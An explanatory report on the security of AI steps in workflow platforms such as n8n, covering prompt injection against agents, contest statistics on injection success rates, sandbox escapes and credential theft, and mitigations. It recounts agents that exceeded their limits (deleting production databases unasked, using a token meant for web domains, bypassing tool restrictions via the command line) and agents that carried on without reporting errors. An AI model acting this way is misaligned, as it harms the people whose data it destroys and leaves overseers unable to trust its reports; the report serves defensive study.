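The best-documented vendor response in the study concerns run-gemini-cli, Google's official tool for using its Gemini model in GitHub workflows. It is a programming tool, not a no-code platform, but the arrangement resembles the shop's. Outsiders comment on a software project, and an AI step reads their comments to help the maintainers sort problems and review code. The step runs with the maintainers' credentials and can post its own comments.

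To guard against injection, Google put the outsider's text in a separate section of the prompt, warned the model that the text was untrusted, and let the command tool run only a short list of commands. JAW still got the model to find a credential and disclose it in a public comment. Fendley and colleagues reported the flaw to Google, which acknowledged it, fixed it and paid them a bounty. The researchers used test copies with artificial secrets, and they don't report that anyone had exploited the flaw against a real project.

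n8n would have prevented one part of this attack in most workflows. Google's agent ran on a machine where the credential was also present, so the model could get at the secret itself, whereas n8n normally keeps secrets away from the model. For the shop, this means that the attack ends when the run does, unless the stranger writes again. It doesn't make the refund or the leaked record any less serious.

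Willison lists similar flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitLab's Duo chatbot, Slack and many other products between 2023 and 2025. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the way stolen data could get out. Someone who combines tools from different companies can't count on such fixes. The mail provider won't stop the shop from sending mail, and the database vendor won't stop the shop from looking up customers, because both are normal uses. The dangerous combination exists only in Maya's workflow, so no vendor is responsible for fixing it.

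### How well current models resist injection

Models have become much better at ignoring hostile text, but their resistance depends heavily on the setting and on how often an attacker can try. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest with 13 models from late 2025 or earlier. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts across 41 scenarios, and 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. To succeed, an attack had to cause a specific harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, leave no sign of it in the model's final answer. In one scenario, the attacker had to get an assistant checking for urgent mail to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from its summary.

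The contest was easier for attackers than most real attacks would be, because participants could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they needed to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound for a single turn, not as real-world frequencies. A person attacking the shop would have to guess which tools it uses, although much of this would be easy to guess if the workflow was copied from a public template. The contest was also harder in one way, because participants had to hide the attack from a user reading the final answer, whereas the shop's workflow runs with no user watching.

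Newer models do better on related tests. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists a 2.0% success rate for attackers after 15 attempts on a test by the security company Gray Swan. The rate was 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8, and 2.8% for Fable 5, the model in Reco's example. No attack on Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software succeeded across 129 browser scenarios.

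TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. In a direct attack, a user tries to override instructions with higher priority. Attacks succeeded more often, 3.77% of the time on average, when the hostile text was in an email, web page or tool response.

It's unclear which of OpenAI's two rates is more relevant to the shop. n8n's AI Agent node receives the customer's email as the user's message, which makes the attack look direct, but it receives text from old emails and customer records through tools. A stranger also may not need to override Maya's instructions. If they never forbid the model to disclose another customer's address, a request for it doesn't conflict with them.

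The shop's chance of a breach differs from both rates because it also depends on how often people attack the shop and what the AI step can reach. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 3.77% per attempt, an attacker who sent twenty emails would have about a 54% chance of at least one success.

But attempts aren't really independent. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from February 2026, operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded. From that rate, the formula predicts at least one success in 86% of cases by the tenth attempt and in virtually all by the two-hundredth. In fact, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases by the two-hundredth attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. Some attacks evidently keep failing however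 often an attacker repeats them, but persistence still helped a great deal. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts, so a model that resists every attempt in one setting may still be vulnerable in another.

Low rates can also reflect weak tests. Willison's *New prompt injection papers* describes an October 2025 study in which researchers adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences and broke them all, though most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. The developers' tests on current models are more demanding than a fixed list of hostile messages. OpenAI, for example, trained a model called GPT-Red to find new attacks. A skilled attacker targeting one company's workflow could still try something that no test covered.

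These figures apply only to the model that a workflow uses. Maya chooses a model when she builds the AI step, and she may leave it there for years because the workflow seems to work. Choosing a more capable model wouldn't necessarily protect her, since Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak relationship between capability and resistance to injection. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the capable models in their contest, had the highest rate of successful attacks against it.

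## How ordinary model errors do damage through broad credentials

Even a model that ignored every hostile email could refund the wrong order. OWASP's definition of excessive agency covers such mistakes as well as attacks, and mistakes seem to be more common in public reports. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 reports of coding agents misusing files. In 130 of them, the model's actions didn't match what the user wanted, while prompt injection played a part in only 21. The ratio may differ for a support mailbox, because strangers can write to it. Attacks may also be underreported, since people notice a deleted folder more easily than a successful attack.

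### Errors that matter in a workflow

The simplest error is a wrong value in an otherwise correct call. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) identifies this as the most common failure when agents use tools, and gives the wrong email recipient and the wrong bank account as examples. It cites a 2024 study, ToolEmu, in which even the safest agent had tool-related failures 23.9% of the time. The models tested are more than two years old, and current ones probably do better. But a support workflow offers many chances for this error, for example when two customers have the same name. The order API can't catch it, because the other customer's order number is also valid.

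A model can also read a vague request too broadly. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) tested reworded versions of harmless requests to find out which ones led agents to do damage. In 22.9% of the harmful cases, the wording stressed a "clean" or "tidy" result, and agents deleted source files and backups as clutter. Ben's request to "sort out the duplicate order" carries the same risk. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) describes a user who asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to close one cryptocurrency position. The agent also moved about 1,446 USDT, a token pegged to the dollar, between the user's wallets. The money stayed with the user, but the agent's access evidently allowed transfers that nobody had requested.

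A retry can repeat an action if the first call only appeared to fail. A service may carry out a request but respond too late, so the model receives an error and calls the tool again. Public examples of this are hard to find. Halamish and Tokarev mention a coding agent whose retries cost $4,200 in three hours, but that was the bill for running the agent, not damage from a repeated action.

Sometimes the model gets past an obstacle by using other access it has. In 77 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, restrictions on an agent's built-in tools didn't apply to its command line, so an agent that couldn't read a file with one tool could read it with a command. In the shop's workflow, an HTTP Request tool that shared the mailbox token would likewise let the model get around the reply tool.

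The model's closing message often doesn't mention any of this. Zhong and colleagues found that the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the reports where its reaction was known. Some errors go unnoticed for months. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a development dataset. Claude Code chose a database costing $375 a month and duplicated services that already existed. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30.

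### A $45 kettle and a late answer

Suppose the customer's broken kettle cost $45 and the shop's policy allows a refund. The model looks up the customer and the order, then correctly calls the webhook to refund $45. The refund system pays, but its response arrives too late. The model receives a timeout error and calls the webhook again, so the shop pays $90 in total.

n8n's default limit of ten rounds allows much more than this. After two lookups, eight rounds remain. One refund call in each would pay out 8 × $45 = $360, which is $315 more than the shop owed. If the customer then wrote to ask for news, a new run would start with another ten rounds.

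The model mistakenly treated a missing answer as a refusal. This lost the shop money because the webhook accepts any number of refunds on the same order. If the webhook's code had rejected the repeat refund, the same mistake would have lost the shop nothing. Other model errors do damage through other permissions.

| What the model gets wrong | What the shop pays | Loss | What made the loss possible |
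|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the call after a late answer | $45 twice | $45 | The webhook accepts any number of refunds |
| Reads a price of 4,500 cents as dollars | $4,500 | $4,455 | The webhook accepts any amount |
| Enters order 7312 instead of 7321 | $240, for another customer's coffee machine | $240 | The webhook accepts any order |
| Refunds a kettle that the policy doesn't cover | $45 | $45 | The task includes deciding which refunds qualify |

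A webhook limited to one refund, on the customer's own order and up to the price paid, would have prevented every loss except the last.

### PocketOS: a token for web domains

The five incidents Ganesan lists in *Agent Authenticator* all involve attacks or malware, so none shows what a model can do by mistake. Ganesan chose them to illustrate how agents' and developers' credentials get stolen or misused, and they can't be used to estimate how common errors are. But one weakness Ganesan identifies, credentials that authorize far more than the task requires, also appears in first-hand accounts of ordinary mistakes.

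On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, whose software runs car-rental businesses. The company's founder, Crane, gives an account of the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it met a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for a token to make the deletion and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains.

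The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered everything, according to *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by its employee Abdelwahab, and Tom's Hardware (2026) quotes Crane confirming the recovery on April 27. A month later, Halamish and Tokarev still reported that some of the data was permanently lost.

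The model chose a deletion that nobody had requested and used a token meant for something else. When Crane asked why, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That explanation is plausible, but the model produced it afterwards, so it isn't a record of why the model acted. The written safety rules in Crane's project didn't stop the call. A "code and action freeze" also failed to stop an agent from the coding platform Replit from wiping the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's live database in July 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

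Crane and Railway disagree about what the token should have allowed. Crane says that Railway's tokens had no scopes and were "effectively root", meaning that each could do anything. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed and this one had the broadest access, though Railway's set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes are limited to one workspace or project, but Crane also wanted to limit which operations a token could perform. A token for the production project alone might still have been able to delete that project's data.

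A person had made much the same mistake eleven days earlier. In *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), a Railway customer reported deleting the volume that held their production data while using the same API call to resolve a conflict between two volumes. A Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the call deleted data immediately and permanently. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), published on May 1, announced that customers now had 48 hours to undo volume deletions made through the API, as they already did for those made from the dashboard.

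### DataTalks.Club: one set-up for two projects

In February 2026 the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost the live system behind DataTalks.Club's online courses. He explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (published as alexeyondata) that he was using Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud systems. Terraform lists what it manages in a state file. Grigorev had left this file on an old computer, so Terraform created duplicates of systems that already existed.

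Grigorev told Claude Code to delete only the duplicates and gave it the old state file for comparison. The agent replaced the current file with the old one, then ran the command that destroys whatever the file lists. This deleted the production database, which held two and a half years of coursework, and all the snapshots he could see. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, found another snapshot and restored the data after 24 hours. Grigorev had bought faster support, which added about 10% to his cloud costs.

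The production system disappeared because the agent destroyed everything the old file covered without first checking what that was. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to the set-up mistake on the new laptop, but that mistake had only created duplicates. Grigorev, who blames himself, saw the plan and let it go ahead because it sounded logical.

He doesn't describe the AWS credential, but it evidently allowed the agent to delete the production database as well as the duplicates. Against Claude's advice, he had also put a new website and the course platform under one Terraform set-up to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. If he had kept them separate, each with its own credentials, a mistake on the new site probably couldn't have reached the courses.

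### Amazon: agreement about the role, not the cause

Accounts of a failure at AWS in December 2025 conflict. According to Gizmodo, employees told the Financial Times that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, ran into a problem while working autonomously and chose to "delete and recreate the environment". This reportedly caused a 13-hour outage in part of mainland China. Kiro's changes normally needed approval from two people, but it was working with an engineer who had broader permissions.

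Amazon attributes the disruption to user error and says it affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". Both sides therefore agree that the access was too broad. Amazon argues that the same problem could have occurred with any tool or by hand, and the Railway customer's mistake supports that general point. But a broad role would explain only how Kiro could delete the environment, not why it did. Neither account describes the original task or how Amazon restored the service.

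Outsiders can seldom settle disputes over whether an AI agent or a person caused the damage, because the logs stay inside the company. In October 2026, a Swedish newspaper's sources blamed an AI agent for deleting the finished season of a television show. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* that the channel's program director blamed human error and a backup that didn't work. The production company still had the raw footage but had to edit the season again.

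### What the surveys counted

SailPoint (2025), which sells identity security, announced that AI agents at 80% of companies had taken unintended actions. SailPoint's full report, *AI agents* (2025), draws on a survey of 353 people with security responsibilities at companies with 1,000 or more employees, each paid a small amount to take part. The survey asked what the company's agents had done beyond their intended scope. One in five respondents chose "never", and the 80% figure counts everyone else.

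The list of actions mixed serious events, such as revealing credentials (reported by 23%), with trivial ones, such as using the internet (26%). The published answers don't include "don't know", although only 52% of respondents said their company could audit all the data an agent accessed, so many of the others may have been guessing.

It's also unclear whether the 80% is a share of all respondents or only of the 82% who said that their company used AI agents. If SailPoint asked only the second group, the share of all companies surveyed would be about 66% (0.80 × 0.82).

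The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports a lower figure. Of 445 IT and security professionals, 53% said that agents had exceeded their intended permissions, and 8% said that this never happened. Zenity, the agent-security company that paid for the survey and helped write the questions, nonetheless says that violations are "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", apparently counting everyone who didn't answer "never". Another security vendor, Token Security, commissioned the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), which also describes incidents as frequent.

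Halamish and Tokarev, who work for the data-security company Cyera, collected 7,246 public records and verified 344 cases of damage by agents, of which 188 involved no outside attacker. They found only 27 cases from January to November 2025. Cases then rose sharply, which they link to wider use of coding agents, though greater press interest could also have contributed. Halamish and Tokarev think that companies keep many incidents quiet, particularly leaks and excessive permissions that cause no visible damage.

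Neither the surveys nor the incident counts give an error rate, because they don't record how many tasks the agents completed without trouble. SailPoint also set no time period in its question and didn't ask about losses, so a company whose agent once opened the wrong folder counts the same as one whose agent repeatedly deleted databases.

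## What a breach of the platform exposes

Someone who breaks into the platform can copy the stored credentials and use them from another computer, where the tool settings, the model's instructions and any approval step have no effect. By contrast, a hostile email or a model's mistake can only make an AI step do what its tools permit.

For a breach of a platform that stores *m* credentials, the tool settings (T) drop out of the earlier formula for reach, and only the scopes (S) count:

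B = S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ Sₘ

Here B is everything the thief can do, and *m* covers every credential on the installation, including those the AI step never uses. Suppose Maya's n8n server also holds a key to the shop's accounting system, for a monthly report. An attacker couldn't get into the accounts by emailing the support address, because the AI step has no tool for them, but a breach of the server would expose them.

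### One key for all the credentials

A website can store its users' passwords in a scrambled form that nobody can reverse, because it only has to check whether a typed password matches. A workflow platform has to send the real secret to another service on every run, so it must have access to a key that decrypts the stored secret.

n8n's *Set a custom encryption key* explains that n8n creates a random key when it first starts, saves it in a folder on the server, and uses it to encrypt each credential before writing the credential to the database. If several n8n processes share a database, they must all have the same key, according to n8n. The encryption protects a stolen copy of the database, such as an old backup, provided the key isn't stored beside it. It gives little protection against someone who controls the running server, which has both.

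GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked secrets, calls this key n8n's "single root of trust". In the version it analysed, n8n also derived the secret that signs login tokens from only half of the key's characters. Someone with the key could forge logins, without knowing any passwords, for users who signed in through their company's identity provider or hadn't yet accepted an invitation. n8n acknowledged and closed the reports, but GitGuardian hadn't confirmed that all the fixes were out when it published its analysis.

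Nobody can realistically guess a long random key, but an administrator can replace it with something easier to remember. GitGuardian found 31,793 n8n servers through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. Of these, 4,398 publicly displayed an identifier derived from the key, so the researchers could check it against weak keys published on GitHub. They found 129 matches, about 3% of the servers they could check.

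### How code escaped from n8n's expressions

An n8n expression, such as the one that copies the sender's address into the mail tool, is a small piece of JavaScript, so n8n has to run code that its users write. Until August 2026, n8n's server by default ran that code in the same process that handled the credentials. Code that got past the restrictions on expressions could read the encryption key and use it to decrypt everything in the credential store.

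n8n restricted expressions in stages. It first broke an expression into its grammatical parts. It then replaced each name with a lookup in a limited set of permitted values, so that the expression couldn't refer to the server's own functions. Finally, it made further checks while the expression ran. But the replacement stage relied on a list of 25 types of syntax in which a name could appear, whereas the specification that Cohen and Fogel used for comparison has 72. n8n left a name unchanged if it appeared in a type that wasn't on the list.

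Cohen and Fogel escaped from this sandbox three times in seven weeks.

| Date of discovery | What the escape got past | n8n's response |
|---|---|---|
| December 21, 2025 | The original restrictions | A fix on December 23 |
| December 24, 2025 | The fix from the day before | Nine security fixes in version 2.4.0, in January 2026 |
| February 7, 2026 | All nine of those fixes | A fix on February 25 |

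All nine January fixes were checks that n8n made while an expression ran. The February escape happened earlier, at the replacement stage, so the new checks did not apply. Cohen and Fogel found it by having a language model write test expressions for each type of syntax missing from the list. They estimate that this takes hours, while a person working by hand might need months.

n8n replied to every report within two days, even over the December holidays, and the researchers praise its security team. The February fix did take 18 days, however.

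Cohen and Fogel conclude that patching can't make this kind of sandbox safe, because JavaScript keeps gaining new syntax and the defenders have to notice every addition. Three escapes don't prove that a complete list is impossible. The figure of 25 out of 72 is also a poor measure of how many holes there were. The researchers confirmed only one of the 47 missing types as exploitable, hadn't tested the other 46 individually, and rated 31 of the 47 as low risk.

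The history of similar sandboxes is better evidence for their view. Several other teams found their own ways out of n8n's sandbox in the same few months. The maintainers of Java's SecurityManager and vm2, a popular JavaScript sandbox, patched escapes for years before deprecating both. More escapes from n8n's old engine have since become public. NIST's *CVE-2026-65591 Detail* describes one that n8n fixed in version 2.30.1, and SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-86083* describes another.

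All these escapes required an account that could edit workflows, such as Ben's in the shop. n8n's sharing rules might stop him from selecting Maya's credentials, but an escape would have given him the key to all of them.

### A public form that needed no account

On the same day as their last escape, Cohen and Fogel found a flaw that a stranger could use. It affected multi-page forms that displayed a visitor's earlier answer, for example to thank them by name. n8n evaluated the expressions on such a page twice, and on the second pass it could treat the visitor's text as an expression. Each pass was safe by itself, so reviewing them separately would not have revealed the flaw.

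By itself, the flaw could leak data from the workflow. Combined with a sandbox escape, it let a stranger run code on the server. The shop's support workflow starts with an email and has no form, but its credentials would still have been at risk if another workflow on the same server had a returns form. n8n fixed the flaw on February 25 by removing the second pass, which turned out to be unnecessary.

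Cohen and Fogel also showed that an attacker could alter a stored credential as well as copy it. Besides the five credentials that the shop's step uses for its work, n8n needs one for the company that runs the language model. The researchers changed a credential of this kind so that requests to the model went through a server they controlled. The workflow still finished normally, and the change survived a restart. In the shop's case, an attacker who did this could read every customer email that n8n sent to the model. They could presumably also change the model's answers, and so choose the tool calls.

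### When reading a file is enough

On a default installation, the encryption key and the database are both files on the server, so a flaw that lets an attacker read files can expose every credential, even if the attacker can't run code.

The best-known example is CVE-2026-21858, which the security company Cyera discovered and named "Ni8mare". It let a stranger read files from the server through certain workflows that start with a form, and it received the maximum severity score of 10. n8n released the fix in version 1.121.0 on November 18, 2025, seven weeks before the date of its advisory, January 7, 2026, so anyone who updated in that time was safe before the flaw became public.

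Exploiting a similar flaw in n8n's Git node required an account that could edit workflows. GitGuardian reproduced an attack that used the flaw to obtain both the encryption key and the encrypted credentials. n8n fixed the flaw in versions 1.123.10 and 2.5.0.

Outsiders can sometimes get past the need for an account because people leak the API tokens for their n8n accounts. GitGuardian found 4,576 n8n API tokens in public code on GitHub, linked to 1,255 server names. It could reach 896 of the servers, and 321 of those (36%) accepted at least one leaked token. Many of the tokens seemed to belong to owners or administrators. With such a token, an outsider could build a workflow that uses the stored credentials, even on a server with every security update installed.

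### How Zapier and n8n separate code from secrets

Zapier runs customer-written code in AWS Lambda, Amazon's service for running pieces of code in separate environments. Code that breaks through the limits of its programming language is still confined to its environment. But Zapier originally used one environment for everyone in a customer's account, and in 2022 Michael Bargury of Zenity showed that this let one user control the code steps of a whole organization. Zapier then gave each user a separate environment. Cohen and Fogel point out that the separation between environments had worked, and that the fault was in who shared each one.

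Cohen and Fogel recommend two changes for platforms like n8n. One is an allowlist that accepts only the few types of syntax workflows need, so new JavaScript syntax stays blocked until someone permits it. The other is to run expressions in isolation from the main program and keep the decrypted secrets in a separate process. The isolation probably matters more, because their comparison of platforms includes expr-eval, an expression evaluator that used an allowlist and still had a serious flaw.

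n8n has since adopted part of this advice. According to n8n's *Expression engine*, the server now evaluates expressions in a V8 isolate, which is a separate copy of the JavaScript engine with its own memory. This became the default in version 2.35, which n8n dates to August 18, 2026, and in version 1.123.73 for people still on the 1.x series. Cohen and Fogel's paper came out in September but describes n8n as it was in March.

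The change leaves some gaps. An administrator can still choose the old engine, which n8n has deprecated and plans to remove. The old engine is also still the default in the editor, which runs in the user's browser. An escape in the browser wouldn't directly expose the server's key, but it might let a malicious workflow act with the rights of whoever opened the workflow.

Isolation can have flaws too. An isolate normally runs inside the same operating-system process as the program that created it, so it is a weaker barrier than the separate process that Cohen and Fogel wanted for secrets. GitLab's *GHSA-hx4h-vr3m-45vh* (2026) records a July flaw through which an expression in the new engine could interfere with the main n8n process. The flaw could stop n8n from working, which is much less serious than the theft of every credential.

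n8n separated longer scripts earlier. Since version 2.0, it has by default run the scripts in its Code nodes in what it calls task runners, which n8n describes as isolated environments with limited access. GitGuardian recommends a stricter setting that puts the runners in a different container from n8n itself.

### How many n8n servers are exposed

Censys, a company that scans the public internet, counted 113,926 servers running n8n in July 2026, more than twice the figure for any other AI-related product. Hinton (2026), in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw*, reports that Censys could read the version number on 89% of them, and that 76% of those ran a release with at least one critical flaw. That is 76,991 servers, or 68% of the total even if none of the servers with unreadable versions had such a flaw.

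Censys points out that an exposed server has not necessarily been compromised. It identified flaws from version numbers and didn't test whether anyone could break in. An attacker might also need an account, or the owner might have switched off the affected feature. But leaving out the flaws that depend on particular settings lowers the share only to 75.9%. The total number of servers is less certain, because GitGuardian's search through Shodan found little more than a quarter as many.

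The servers are often out of date because n8n releases new versions so quickly. The median server was 103 releases behind, which is about four months. If that delay hasn't changed, the typical exposed server in early December 2026 still runs a release from early August, before n8n made isolated expressions the default.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists a critical flaw in n8n's expressions from December 2025 as exploited, according to GCVE (2025). This flaw is separate from those that Cohen and Fogel found. The listing doesn't show how many servers attackers reached or what they took.

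Attackers have also stolen credentials from n8n without breaking in. In January 2026 they published add-ons that posed as ordinary integrations, and at least eight of them collected credentials while workflows ran, according to Hinton. Anyone who installed one put the attacker's code on their own server. Version 3.0 of n8n, now in early access, blocks unverified add-ons by default, according to n8n's *v3.0 Breaking changes*.

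### Attacks on Langflow

Langflow is an open-source tool for building AI agents and workflows, and it often holds keys to other systems. The security company VulnCheck set up real, vulnerable Langflow servers as decoys and recorded what attackers did with them. *Same Target, Different Playbooks* (Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity) describes an attacker who got into one on May 20, 2026, eight days after it went online. Ten days later, the attacker ran a program that collected credentials and sent them to an outside server in about 20 seconds. A second attacker used a decoy to mine cryptocurrency, so attackers don't target these servers only for their stored keys.

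On August 30, attackers began using another Langflow flaw, which let anyone run code without logging in. The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit Critical Langflow and Rails Flaws in Credential-Probing and C2 Activity* (2026) reports that VulnCheck detected more than 50 attempts within a few hours and 360 by the next day. The attackers looked for OpenAI and AWS keys and Langflow's own secret key. According to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*, the flaw had been public since January and affected only versions up to 1.4.2. By late August the current version was 1.11.5, so the attackers were looking for servers that nobody had updated in a long time.

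CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) reports that attempts to exploit a different Langflow flaw came from 275 IP addresses between August 19 and 31. The flaw could expose the key that signs Langflow's login tokens.

All 360 of VulnCheck's detections were on its decoys, so they show that attackers were searching for keys but not that any company lost one. VPNCentral's *Hackers Exploit Langflow Flaw to Steal AWS Keys and Build NATS-Based Botnet* reports that attackers used AWS keys stolen through Langflow to explore cloud accounts. That report is second-hand, and the keys may have come from decoys, since researchers sometimes leave working keys in them to see who uses them. CISA lists six Langflow flaws as exploited, so attackers have certainly used the platform's flaws outside the laboratory.

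In late October IBM, which handles Langflow's vulnerability reports, announced two more flaws, both exploitable without an account. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) also reports that Langflow had an automatic login, on by default until version 1.13.0, that signed visitors in as administrators without a password. The code's description included a warning to use it only in development, but anyone who put a server online without changing the setting would have had it on.

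### Salesloft Drift: one company's tokens, hundreds of customers

The theft of tokens from Salesloft in 2025 had many confirmed victims. Salesloft owns Drift, a chat agent that businesses put on their websites, and stored OAuth tokens that let Drift work with those businesses' customer records in Salesforce. Between August 8 and 18, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's threat intelligence team reported the thefts and said they might have affected more than 700 organizations. The attackers also read email in a few Google Workspace accounts that customers had connected to Drift.

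The security company Mandiant found that the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June. They then got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. The tokens were valid and the requests appeared to come from Drift, so the attackers didn't need a flaw in Salesforce. They also didn't have to log in, so the customers' passwords and second login factors made no difference.

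The attackers then searched the exported records for more secrets, such as AWS keys. Customers had pasted some of these secrets into support cases while asking for help. Cloudflare, one of the affected companies, found 104 of its API tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all. Similarly, a thief who takes the shop's mailbox token may find other people's passwords in old support messages.

The language model behind Drift's chat agent played no part in the theft. Zapier, Make and n8n's cloud service also hold tokens for many customers, so a breach at any of them could spread in the same way. A company that runs its own n8n server avoids this shared risk, but it has to install security updates itself, and Censys's figures suggest that many server owners are slow to do so.

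### Replacing stolen credentials

Changing the encryption key doesn't make stolen credentials safe. n8n 3.0 turns on key rotation by default. n8n's *Rotate encryption keys* says the feature is available on self-hosted servers but not on n8n Cloud. With key rotation, a separate data key encrypts the credentials, and the server's original key protects the data key. The owner can replace the data key, but someone with the original key and a current copy of the database could still recover the new one. n8n can't change the original key on an existing database.

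Rotation also does not affect a credential that a thief has already decrypted, which works until someone cancels it at the service that issued it. Cohen and Fogel advise anyone who has run a version with a known escape to assume a breach and replace every stored credential. This is a lot to ask of owners who have seen no signs of an attack, though an attacker who only copies the database may leave few.

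After the Drift theft, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on August 20, so the stolen ones all stopped working at the same time. The shop can't cancel all its credentials in one step. Maya would first have to update n8n, or the attacker could take the new credentials too. She would then cancel the mailbox and chat tokens, create new keys for the customer records and the order API, and change the refund secret both in n8n and in the code behind the webhook. For the model provider's credential, she would have to check the address as well as replace the key, because if the attacker had changed the address, n8n would send them the new key on the next run.

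## How to narrow what an AI step can reach

A thief can do much less with a copied token that only reads order statuses than with one that can cancel orders. Narrowing a credential at the service makes S smaller in the earlier formulas, which shrinks both what the model can do (R) and what a thief can do (B). Narrowing a tool inside n8n makes T smaller, which shrinks only R. But tool settings can be much more exact than scopes, so the shop needs to narrow both the credential and the tool.

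### Narrower access at the service

The simplest measure is to connect the workflow to accounts with access to little data. The shop's chat bot can read every channel it has joined, so Maya can narrow its access by removing it from every channel except support. Administrators can limit database permissions in a similar way. In OWASP's example, a model that recommends products only needs to read the products table, so its database account should have no access to other tables and no right to change anything.

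Many services also offer narrower tokens for the same account. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, describe an agent that connects to GitHub's MCP server with an older type of token. The agent can use about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every repository its user can access. Summarizing the open issues in one repository requires only two read-only tools. A newer, fine-grained token could limit the agent to reading that repository, which would have prevented the leak of private repositories that Willison described.

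Short-lived tokens limit how long a stolen copy works. Parkinson and colleagues point out that a GitHub App can issue tokens that expire after an hour and work only on named repositories. Expiry hardly restrains the model, though, because an agent can do damage before its token expires. The agent at PocketOS deleted a database in nine seconds. The platform must also store a longer-lived secret to get new tokens, and a thief who controls the server could take that secret too.

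OAuth token exchange (RFC 8693) lets a program trade one token for another. The program sends the token-issuing server a token representing the person it is working for, and can add a second token representing itself. It can also name the service it wants to call and the scope it needs. If the server's rules allow the exchange, the program gets a new token, which can be narrower than the original and expire sooner. The standard doesn't require the new token to be narrower, so whoever runs the server has to write rules that do.

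*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) lists two related OAuth extensions. Resource indicators restrict a token to particular services, and Rich Authorization Requests add structured details about what the token permits.

If Ben starts the support step from the chat window, a token exchange could give the step a token with only his permissions, much like an end-user credential. But a customer with a broken kettle has no token to exchange, and the shop's order API accepts only a static key.

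Even a well-chosen scope usually specifies the type of operation but not the values used in it. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a bank can ask whether an agent may make transfers, but not whether it may send $100 to Bob. A scope for transfers up to $500 would still let the agent send $499. No fixed scope could express "a quarter of my balance", because the agent has yet to look up the balance. Rich Authorization Requests can include exact values, but then each call needs its own authorization.

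The code behind a service can check values that a scope can't. OWASP recommends that the receiving system authorize every request itself instead of relying on the model. For the shop, this means adding the missing checks to the refund webhook. OWASP also suggests rate limits, which give someone more time to notice a bad refund before the next one but don't prevent the first.

### Limits on credentials, tools and nodes in n8n

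According to n8n, a credential's domain setting can let HTTP Request nodes send the credential to all domains, a specific list, or none. Maya should choose none for the mailbox credential, so that nobody can use an HTTP Request node to get around the reply tool.

The setting has no effect in the credential's own node, so a Gmail tool that can delete mail could still do so. It also limits only where requests go, so if Maya allows the order API's domain, the setting permits requests to cancel an order as well as requests for its status.

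The builder can fix the most important values within each tool. A reasonable rule is that the workflow should supply any value that determines who receives something, which record changes or how much money moves, while the model supplies text. The builder should choose read-only operations where they are enough. The builder should also delete tools left over from testing, since OWASP lists forgotten extensions among the causes of excessive functionality.

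A cap belongs in an ordinary step that compares two numbers. n8n recommends its If node for exact rules such as "amount > 10000". It gave this advice when introducing a node for Jev, a model that picks one of the outcomes the builder has listed and returns its confidence. If the shop only needed to sort mail into refunds, deliveries and everything else, a node like that would be enough, and it would need no tools.

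Node type policies, which n8n released on October 13, 2026, apply across the platform. A policy is an ordered list of rules with a default action, and each rule allows, denies or delegates one type of node or a whole package. n8n applies the policy for the whole instance first:

- If it denies a node, no project can use it.
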